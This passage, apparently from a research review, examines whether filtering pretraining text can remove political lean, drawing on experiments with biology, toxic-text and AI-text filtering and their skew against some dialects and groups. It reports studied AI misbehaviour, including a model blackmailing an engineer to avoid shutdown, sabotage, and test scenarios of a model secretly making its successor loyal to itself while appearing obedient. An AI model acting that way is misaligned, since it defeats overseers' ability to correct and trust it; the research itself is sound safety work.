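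If political lean resembles style more than facts, it could come back quickly, though nobody has tested this. A political filter would also face two problems that a biology filter doesn't. The first is that political text is free and abundant. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more steps of retraining would cost little, and they rely partly on the shortage of good biology text. The question set and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to make. The second problem is that post-training data can contain political text, as OLMo 3's does, so a base model trained without it might start relearning the subject before the public used the model.

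### When the prompt supplies the missing text

Even a durable gap mostly closes when the prompt includes the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance when they saw only the questions, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when they could also read the abstract. The researchers suggest that a small difference remained because the best answers combine the passage with background knowledge.

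Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the abstracts. This is useful for keeping models from helping with weapons, but it would be an odd aim for political topics, because people want a chatbot that can summarise a newspaper article.

Many chatbots search the web before answering. If someone asked a politically filtered model about rent control, it could fetch a few articles and base its answer on them. It would then have much of the information that the filter had removed, but only what the search engine returned. A column on rent control makes an argument and may leave out the best reply, whereas each abstract in the biology test contained a correct answer.

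*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that the more faithfully a model follows the documents it retrieves, the more likely their stance is to carry over into its answer. Whoever controls those documents may therefore be able to steer the answer's stance. This applies to any model that searches, but background knowledge probably offers some protection. For example, a model trained on tenants' arguments can identify which ones a landlords' article omits, while a model with no training on the subject can only check the article for internal consistency.

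A model given an article from each side can still write a factually correct answer that amplifies one side's framing. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) studies answers built from one article per political stance. These answers can be slanted because the model has to condense many facts into a few, and standard training doesn't penalise an unbalanced selection. If a filtered model kept a lean from the rest of its training text, that lean might affect which facts it selects, even though all the political facts came from the prompt.

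O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in the models' ability to use a passage they are given, because a company that runs its own model could leave sensitive knowledge out of pretraining and give trusted users access to it through a database. A developer who wanted a neutral model could similarly supply a balanced briefing on each political issue. Outsiders could check a briefing much more easily than a training corpus. But the neutrality would then come from the briefing, and an unfiltered model could use the same one.

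### Knowledge, disposition and political stance

O'Brien and colleagues propose a reason why filtering succeeded for biology but had less encouraging results in two studies of toxic text. They suggest that filtering works for *knowledge* that is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, such as a scientific fact. It may not work for *propensities*, which are tendencies to behave in ways that don't depend on precise knowledge. Their examples are toxicity, willingness to go along with harmful requests, and "aligning with a particular set of principles".

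They tested this idea on two models of 1.7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained, one of them on data without toxic and harmful text. Retraining the filtered model to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder than retraining the unfiltered one, and examples in the prompt swayed the filtered model more easily. This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is thin because the models were small and differed from the biology models in size, training data, filter and the kind of behaviour tested. The researchers who ran the tests warn against assuming that the result holds for large models.

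*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that its results probably extend to "fuzzy" characteristics, such as a model's character, but it tested only medicine. *Alignment Pretraining* directly tested the effect of filtering on a disposition by removing text about AI.

No experiment has applied the hypothesis to politics, so what follows is inference. Some political facts, like the biology facts, are precise and appear in few documents. One example is how much notice a landlord must give in a particular city. A filter could probably keep a model from learning this. Other political facts are just as precise but appear almost everywhere, such as the name of a country's president. To keep a model from learning that name, a filter would have to catch nearly every mention, including those in sports reports and celebrity news.

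Political stance seems harder to filter out. A general sympathy for tenants, or for property owners, doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model could still learn it from the remaining text as a hidden prior. This sympathy also resembles the researchers' example of aligning with a set of principles. If the hypothesis is right, a filter would remove the details that a balanced answer needs more effectively than the lean it was meant to correct.

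The division isn't perfectly clean, because some stances depend on knowledge. A model can hardly take sides on a local housing law that is absent from its training data. The scripted Chinese news also shows that a few million tokens on a narrow subject can change what a model writes about a government. Removing such text might work where one source dominates the training data on a subject, but it seems much less promising for broad questions such as how far the state should interfere with property.

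## Removing toxic text: effects on behaviour and on whose language remains

O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works better on knowledge than on behavioural tendencies. Toxicity is the tendency that developers have tried longest to filter out. Researchers usually call text toxic if it is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Developers still remove such text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering harmful and "not safe for work" content from pretraining data, though only in general terms. Heated political language overlaps with toxic language, so research on toxicity filtering is more relevant to politics than the biology experiments are. But the researchers measured toxicity, social bias or compliance with harmful requests, not political stance.

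### What filtering does to a base model

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and three more on filtered versions of it. They scored every document with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and removed those above a threshold. The strictest threshold left only 22% of the documents. They then had each model continue a large set of prompts, 25 times each. With harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 44% for the unfiltered model to 17% for the most strictly filtered one. With toxic prompts, it fell from 87% to 41%. However, the most strictly filtered model predicted ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

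Milder filtering had a smaller effect. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing the most toxic 9% of the Pile lowered several measures of toxic output by 18% on average. It also made the model about 1% worse at recognising toxic text.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that removing all toxic or hateful sentences (3.39% of the total) from a small training corpus significantly reduced bias in the resulting models. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of harmless sentences, which hurt performance as much but didn't reduce bias as much. The toxic sentences themselves were therefore responsible for some of the bias.

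Filtering can evidently weaken a model's disposition, at least before post-training. But filtering partisan text can leave the imbalance between the two political sides unchanged, whereas filtering toxic text leaves less toxicity to learn from.

### Why some toxic text can help

Few people use a base model directly, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* how toxic a model remains after a developer has tried to correct it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They trained two models at each proportion of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% of the corpus in steps of five percentage points.

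As expected, more 4chan text generally made the base models more toxic. After correction, the order reversed, and the models with 10% 4chan text were usually the least toxic. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts from the Toxigen test.

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
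| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak activation steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong activation steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The last row overstates the benefit, because strong steering damaged general text prediction more in the model with 4chan text. On a second set of prompts, the two models were about equally toxic when steering had reduced their prediction quality by about the same amount. The result for preference training is more convincing. On that second set, toxicity after preference training was 29.7 in the C4 model and 13.0 in the model with 4chan text, with almost no difference in prediction quality. Preference training is also one of the methods a developer would use to teach balanced answers.

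Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along some other concept's direction. That other concept might be one the developer wants to keep, such as informal speech. With an entanglement of 0.2, the same push would do much less collateral damage.

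The researchers tested this in a tiny network that had to store 12 short sequences in four dimensions. When they made some sequences rare in the training data, those became more entangled than the others. Adding more examples of them brought their entanglement back down to about the average.

The researchers measured entanglement in the full models only indirectly, by training a simple classifier on each of the model's 384 attention heads (small components of the network) to tell toxic text from harmless text. The classifiers' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained without any. But the 4chan model had more heads with highly accurate classifiers, which matters because steering acts on the 30 best heads. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

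*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that this needn't contradict its medical results, because a model can recognise a missing subject by its unfamiliar tokens, whereas toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a different way. Partisan text also mostly uses familiar words in a different way.

If partisanship works like toxicity, a model trained on very little partisan text might represent it indistinctly and be harder to train into balance. This is conjecture, because the researchers didn't test the models' political stance, even though the 4chan posts they added came from the site's "politically incorrect" board and were partly political. By Welbl and colleagues' measure, only 0.6% of C4 is toxic, whereas about 6% of OLMo 2's pretraining corpus is politically slanted, so an ordinary corpus may already contain enough partisan text for a model to represent it distinctly.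 In that case, adding more would bring little benefit and removing most of it could do harm.

### Filtering compared with rewriting and adding

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested filtering against several alternatives. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. Harmful text here included fraud, hacking and violence as well as abuse. Besides filtering, they tried three additions:

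- For text with scores of 1 to 3, a language model wrote new versions that explained the context and the harm. It turned the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
- For scores of 4 and 5, it wrote dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other person politely refuses and gives a reason.
- It then turned those dialogues into articles on the ethics involved, which the researchers call moral education.

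After post-training taught them to refuse harmful requests, all the models refused almost every one. The researchers then trained them on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
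| Moral education also added | 20.0% |

Filtering alone left the model less robust than no filtering. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. For their best version, they also inserted a special tag throughout harmful passages during pretraining, so that the model could later avoid continuations it associated with the tag. This lowered the attack success rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they added the tag only in post-training.

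The experiment is good evidence against filtering alone, but it doesn't show that filtering is useless when combined with other methods. Each version built on the one before, so the results don't show whether the same additions would have worked as well on unfiltered text. The test also concerns refusals, which are a different kind of behaviour from giving a balanced answer about rent control.

Rewriting also has drawbacks. In the BabyLM experiment, rewriting toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the language model that rewrote them introduced its own style and biases. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) found that rewriting a corpus made the resulting models much less toxic, but could weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and rhetoric, which are ordinary tools of political argument. Rewriting a political text would also mean adding context and perhaps a moral. Hardly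 anyone disputes the moral of a lynching postcard, but the two sides of the abortion debate would write very different morals for a text about abortion.

### Whose language remains

Welbl and colleagues also found that the unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but after filtering it did worse on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, prediction worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. It also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in the English typical of white Americans.

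Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern when they detoxified GPT-2 after pretraining instead of filtering its corpus. One method multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by 2.1 on harmless tweets by white Americans and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The cause they identify also applies to filters. People who label training examples for toxicity classifiers often misjudge African American English as toxic, and much real abuse mentions minorities. Classifiers therefore learn to associate the dialect and words such as "gay" or "Muslim" with toxicity.

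Word lists can also remove more of one dialect than another. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list of forbidden words used for C4 removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in white Americans' English. This reduced the ratio of African American English documents to white Americans' English documents to 0.62 times its original value, or (1 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.062).

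Newer filters have not solved the problem. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automated filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white Americans' English. Three native speakers also read samples from the filtered C4 and judged that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were probably not by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Filtered text can therefore misrepresent a group as well as underrepresent it.

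The exact removal rates are uncertain because both studies used the same automatic classifier to identify the dialect. The native speakers found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half of the C4 texts that the classifier selected. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of musicians.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) is the broadest comparison of filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers increasingly describe their filters only in generic terms. They then tested seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

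| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
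| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The first five filters target harmful text, and each removed the largest share from a group of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically make women less visible. The effect is consistent in direction but small. Even the list of sexual words reduced mentions of Western women relative to Western men by only 2%. Among Western women, these filters removed pornographic actors most often, so part of the effect was intended.

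The last two filters, which select for quality, changed the balance far more and in the opposite direction. The Reddit-based filter raised mentions of Western women relative to Western men by 21%. It was also poor at removing harmful text, keeping 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged. The study can't show whose writing disappears because it counts the people mentioned in a text and doesn't identify its author.

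### A filter for heated political language

These findings suggest that a filter for heated political language would remove more of some groups' speech than others', and so skew the remaining text. Researchers have shown this skew for dialect and, to a small extent, for gender. For politics it is largely conjecture. In 2022 the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* described discrimination by political leaning as under-explored.

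The closest evidence comes from a quality filter. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. With education, home values and other factors held constant, articles from counties where the Republican vote share was ten points higher scored about 1.1 points lower out of 100. The researchers doubt that politics is the cause, since Republican areas are also more rural, and think wealth and geography explain the difference better. Even so, if a filter removes more rural writing, it will probably remove more writing by Republicans.

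The same filter favoured political subjects. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Ordinary quality filtering may therefore increase the share of political text in a corpus while narrowing the range of people who wrote it.

The people who label the examples also influence what a toxicity filter removes. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people rated the toxicity of 15 posts. More conservative raters tended to judge African American English and vulgar language as more toxic. A developer who hired mostly conservative raters would probably get a filter that removed more of both. Black Americans vote mainly for Democrats, so such a filter might remove more text from the left, while the GPT-3 filter probably removed more from the right. However, removing African American English would change a whole corpus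 only slightly, because the dialect makes up only about 0.07% of C4.

Political anger is much more common. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) classified 15.2% of a large set of election posts as toxic. Right-leaning posts outnumbered left-leaning ones by 2.9 to 1. A filter that removed 20% of the right-leaning posts and 10% of the left-leaning ones would lower that ratio to 2.6, and one with the rates reversed would raise it to 3.3. The overall toxicity rate isn't enough to tell whether a filter would raise or lower the ratio.

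The direction could also vary by issue. A tenant facing eviction may post an angry message about rents, while a landlords' association publishes a calm policy paper. A filter for tone would delete the message and keep the paper, though both take a side. On gun control, it might instead delete a gun owner's angry post and keep a medical association's statement in favour of stricter laws. A developer could check for this before training by running the filter on equal numbers of texts from each side of an issue and comparing how many it removes.

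## Removing text about AI: how a model behaves when a topic is missing

Toxic language can appear in text on any subject, so toxicity filters don't show what happens when a whole subject is missing. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with the subject of AI. The web has a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive or attack people, from science fiction to technical papers on the risks. Developers usually tell a chatbot that it is an AI, so it may behave like the AIs in such writing. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment ("misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want). They removed this writing from pretraining and measured the resulting model's choices. This is the closest published experiment to removing political text and measuring a model's political stance.

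### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Each model was pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained on 50 billion tokens.

- The **unfiltered** model started from the unfiltered model in the biology experiment.
- The **filtered** model learned from text without most discussion of AI.
- A third model had **negative text added**, about AI systems making bad choices.
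- A fourth had **positive text added**, about AI systems making good ones.

The last two also kept all the ordinary web text about AI.

The filter deleted documents that contained certain terms. Some terms were enough on their own, such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet", the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. Others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and the researchers replaced the deleted text by repeating documents that had passed. They designed the list of terms to catch all 230 of their sample documents about AI misalignment or conflict between humans and other intelligent beings, and accepted many false positives as a result. One deleted document was a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. "Transformer", the name of a type of neural network,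 was enough on its own to delete a document, so the filter presumably removed articles about electrical transformers too.

Language models wrote the added text, which consisted of almost 15 million documents in the form of news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. In each one, an AI faces a dilemma, chooses either the good or the bad option, and has reasons for rejecting the other. These documents made up about 1% of the training text of the models that received them.

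The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two options each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it loyal to the model's own values while having it look obedient to evaluators. The researchers presented each scenario in eight versions, half with the options swapped. They had generated the added documents from 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

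### What removal changed

The table shows how often the base models made undesirable choices. The last row shows an extra model whose training combined filtering with positive text.

| Base model | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Negative text added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive text added | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, with positive text added | 4% | 4% |

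Removing the topic reduced undesirable choices by about a third in the first set of scenarios and by almost half in the second. This is good evidence that filtering pretraining text can change a model's disposition. But adding positive text reduced undesirable choices far more, even though the researchers added only about a ninth as much text as the filter removed.

A model that picked at random would make undesirable choices 50% of the time, and the unfiltered model's rate was not far from that. If removing text about AI had left the model with no disposition, its rate should have moved towards 50%, but it moved further away. Something other than descriptions of AI made the filtered model choose the better option more often than chance.

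The experiment doesn't identify the source of this behaviour. The filter may have missed some text about AI, since the researchers checked it on a few hundred labelled documents and it preserved basic knowledge of the subject. A more likely source is writing about people. The scenarios are about honesty, loyalty and obedience, and a model can learn from text unrelated to computers what people think of an employee who secretly sabotages a project. The wording of the options may also have helped. One undesirable option begins "Exploit the vulnerability", which sounds wrong whether a person or an AI does it. Midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so the models had plenty of practice at recognising a proper answer. Repeating the test with a human employee in place of the AI would help separate these explanations.

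Part of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models may come from a habit of favouring one answer position, rather than from anything to do with AI. The unfiltered model had the strongest such habit, which pulls the score towards 50%. This effect is probably small. For most prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. If a model with the filtered model's preferences chose one position 60% of the time out of habit, its score would rise only from 31% to about 35%.

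Removal looked worse in a second test, which used about 8,000 multiple-choice questions on personality. The researchers again told the models that they were AI systems. One question was whether it is all right to destroy someone's business as payback, and two of the four answers were vindictive. The filtered base model gave more answers of this kind than the unfiltered one, and it stayed closer to chance on ordinary traits such as extraversion. The researchers think it had a poor understanding of how an AI should behave.

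On this test, removing text about AI did produce something like ignorance, so one filtered model that looked better behaved on the first test seemed to know less on the second. A developer who removed political text and then ran only one questionnaire could be misled in the same way.

### What survived post-training

The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, which consisted of about 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. Some of the examples concerned safety, though mostly misuse by people rather than the kind of deception in the test. The table shows how often the models made undesirable choices after this training, under three system prompts, in the scenarios with matching documents.

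| Chat model | No description of the model | "You are an AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Negative text added | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Positive text added | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, with positive text added | 15.6% | 10.6% | 7.3% |

The benefit of adding positive text largely remained after post-training. Without a description of the model, the benefit of filtering shrank from 14 percentage points to 4, because post-training improved the unfiltered model while the filtered one stayed the same. Filtering also gave no consistent further gain when the researchers added positive text.

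The second column suggests that filtering made the model less sensitive to being told it was an AI assistant. The unfiltered model chose worse when told this, while the filtered model hardly changed. In the textbook scenarios, too, the unfiltered model went from 29.2% to 38.8% and the filtered one from 24.6% to 25.7%. This fits the researchers' hypothesis, since the words "AI assistant" can only evoke an unflattering character if the model has learned one. A model trained without political text might similarly react less when a user mentions being a Republican. That would make it less likely to tell people what they want to hear, but also worse at interpreting their questions.

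Before post-training, the model with negative text made more undesirable choices than any of the other three main models, but afterwards it did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. The researchers compare this with the 4chan experiment, in which some toxic text made toxicity easier to correct later. That can't fully explain the result, because negative text added only in midtraining had the opposite effect. The model that received it late still made undesirable choices 44.6% of the time after post-training. The score of the model with negative text throughout also dropped early in midtraining, although the proportion of negative documents hadn't changed, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

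Some of these differences may be due to chance. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers couldn't afford to train several copies of each, so their error margins cover differences between prompts but not between training runs. Random variation in training could therefore explain the 4-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered chat models, though it almost certainly doesn't explain the drop from 45% to 9%.

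To test whether the results would last, the researchers also trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The scores stayed close to where post-training had left them. An early draft had reported that the unfiltered model returned to its old behaviour after such training, but the researchers withdrew this claim when a larger run didn't show it. But after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and neither filtering nor positive text protected them.

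Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. On seven standard tests, the filtered chat model averaged 48% and the unfiltered one 49%, while the model with positive text throughout averaged 45%. So removing a topic that takes up a tenth of the corpus may do little harm, at least on tests that don't cover that topic.

### When the text arrives, and how closely it matches the test

Among other objections, readers of the early draft suggested that the content of the positive documents might matter more than when the model saw them. If so, adding them to a finished base model would work as well as including them from the start. The researchers agreed that this needed testing, and the published version includes more models that received positive text only late in training.

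| When the positive text was added | Base model | Chat model, no description | Chat model, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Only in midtraining | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Only in an extra billion tokens at the very end | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Changing only midtraining, the last tenth of base training, produced the full benefit in the base model. After post-training, between half and four fifths of that benefit remained, depending on the system prompt. Training on the extra billion tokens worked even better, although they contained no more positive text than midtraining had. The objection was largely right, because early exposure added little.

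Adding text has a practical advantage over removing it, because a developer can take an existing base model, add documents at the end, and try again if the result is poor. Removing text requires pretraining again from the beginning. The experiments didn't include a filter applied only in midtraining.

A more damaging objection is that the documents resemble the test. For each scenario in the first set, the models had read thousands of documents in which an AI made the right choice in a similar situation. The researchers also tried two collections of stories that were less like the test. One contained classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a good AI companion. The other was about a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented token. Both were much less effective than the original documents, and the researchers accept that similarity to the test may be the main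 reason.

They also suggest that most of a novel is plot and scenery. By one researcher's estimate, the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the character should behave. The textbook scenarios give some support to a broader effect, because undesirable choices in them fell from 40% to 6% without matching documents. But the textbook covers many of the same risks as the articles behind the first set, so the two sets of scenarios may not have been very different. None of this affects the result for filtering, since nobody wrote the remaining web text to suit the test.

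One reader worried that the filtered model might misjudge its own actions during later training, because most information on whether an AI's action is good or bad is in text about AI. The researchers replied that they didn't expect to recommend filtering, because they feared it would make models much worse at reasoning about AI, including when models advise policymakers on its risks. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on both this experiment and *Deep Ignorance*, later called the gain from filtering a "modest improvement". He said the team hadn't made filtering a central recommendation because adding positive text worked far better.

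### Results from larger models

The four models are small, and their post-training didn't include the long reinforcement learning that companies now use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reused the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of positive documents, another on the same amount of negative documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but gave them no safety training.

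On the original scenarios, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic tests of chat behaviour, positive and negative documents had similar effects on average, and both copies did better than the one without extra documents. All three performed about equally in tests where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent as a subject, whichever option the AI in the story took. If so, this would count against removal, which makes a subject less prominent. The explanation is tentative, because the experiment included no filtered model and there were exceptions in both directions.

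Anthropic had better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why an earlier Claude model sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that because the model's safety training was almost entirely chat, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters when it could act on its own. In a related test of sabotage, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

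The researchers then trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories of well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. The stories weren't written to match the test, so the objection about similarity applies less here. If political stance works the same way, a lean from pretraining would show mainly in situations that post-training didn't cover. A model might give balanced answers about rent control in a chat but still favour one side when drafting a city's housing budget by itself.

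A newer experiment, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), found that the effect of such documents was easy to undo. The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples of assignments in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still described and endorsed the rules about as often as before.

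Slanted documents make up a similar share of OLMo 3's post-training data. The comparison is loose, because every example in the shipping experiment was about the same kind of decision, while OLMo's slanted documents are mixed in with conversations on all kinds of topics. Still, a developer who changed the politics of the pretraining data and ignored the post-training data could easily lose the effect. Baines and colleagues didn't test removal, but post-training might shift a model pretrained without political text even more easily, since there would be no earlier political training to override.

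### How far the result carries over to politics

The AI experiment shows that removing a topic can change a model's disposition without eliminating it. The same is probably true of politics, since a model trained without political text could keep a hidden prior from the rest of its training data. The tendency that remained in the AI experiment was welcome because nearly everyone prefers an honest AI to a deceptive one, but half the public might reject a political tendency that remained.

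The size of the effect is harder to carry over to political topics, because text about AI describes the kind of character that the system prompt assigns to the model. An article on abortion describes what people think about abortion, and a chatbot has no reason to identify with either side. Removing such articles might therefore change the model's stance less than removing stories about rogue computers changed its conduct. Some political text is about chatbots, such as the many news reports that they lean left. If self-fulfilling misalignment is real, those reports could contribute to the lean they describe, but nobody seems to have tested this.

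Text about AI was probably easier to remove than text about politics would be, because AI, like virology, has its own vocabulary. Even so, the filter had to flag more than 9% of the data to catch nearly all the negative portrayals of AI.

Two experiments suggest that *adding* documents to training data can change a model's values on topics other than AI safety. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One model's documents explained them by the value of affordable goods, and the other's by favouring America. Both models then learned from the same examples of those preferences. Each applied the value from its own documents to other questions, so the documents had determined which value it learned from the examples.

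Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied concern for animals, a value that people do disagree about. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that associated this concern with competent institutions and helpful AI systems. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison is uneven because the first model saw about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Its advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. A value that ordinary post-training neither rewards nor opposes may fade, and a political stance could fade in much the same way.

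Adding text is also harder for political topics, because issues such as rent control have no agreed answer. The AI researchers knew which choice they wanted the AI in their documents to make, and that choice was hardly in dispute, since GPT-5.2, playing a helpful and harmless assistant, picked the undesirable option in less than 1% of the scenarios. By contrast, documents in which a wise AI recommends a rent cap would make the model partisan. Adding an equal number on the other side might produce balance, inconsistency or a habit of picking whichever side the question hints at.

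A developer could instead add documents that show an AI assistant behaving in ways both sides accept. For example, an assistant asked about rent control would explain the tenants' case and the landlords' case in terms each side would recognise, and decline to choose between them. Such documents would be about the model itself, like the ones that worked best in *Alignment Pretraining*. They would also contain many political arguments, so a filter that removed political text would need an exception for them.

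## Political attitudes learned from text that is not about politics

A model pretrained without text about AI still chose the better option in dilemmas about AI more often than chance, perhaps because its training data included so much text about people. Similarly, a model could develop a political lean even if every document about rent control, abortion and elections were deleted from its corpus, because the remaining novels, science textbooks and classified ads might be enough to produce one.

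Most of the relevant experiments take a model already trained on a great deal of political text and train it further on a small set of harmless text. Any political lean that appears afterwards may come from the earlier text, with the harmless text only bringing it out. A few teams have instead pretrained models from scratch on old books and newspapers, which contain almost nothing about today's controversies but do cover those of their own period.

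### Training on facts, film reviews and mathematics

During post-training, developers often use a *reward model* to score the chat model's answers, and train the chat model towards answers that score well. A reward model that gives left-leaning statements higher scores could therefore push the chat model to the left. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* tested whether a reward model can learn this bias from facts alone.

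The researchers took three base models from the Pythia family, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each to score true statements above false ones. They did this separately with four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit false answers, and simple facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini. The resulting 12 kinds of reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. One pair matched a left-leaning call for police reform to address systemic racism with a right-leaning call to give the police more power to maintain order. In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

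Political facts in the training data seem unlikely to explain these attitudes. The researchers found very little political material, such as a science question with "human actions" as the correct answer on the cause of recent global warming, and they removed it before training. A second search, in which GPT-3.5 checked 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found little.

The researchers also tested whether style could explain the reward models' political lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain "not" more often, a model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing that word. They trained a simple classifier that saw only sequences of up to three words. On the facts written by AI, it leaned much as the reward models did, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets, its lean had no clear relationship to that of the reward models.

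The lean also varied by topic. The table shows which side's statements scored higher and by how much, calculated by adding the coefficients in the researchers' regression. The ordinary reward models learned from human preferences. Reward models can use different scales, so the score gaps in the two columns are only roughly comparable.

| Topic | Trained on true and false statements | Ordinary reward models |
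|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | left, by 0.23 | left, by 0.67 |
| Renewable energy | left, by 0.11 | left, by 0.86 |
| Climate change | left, by 0.07 | left, by 1.37 |
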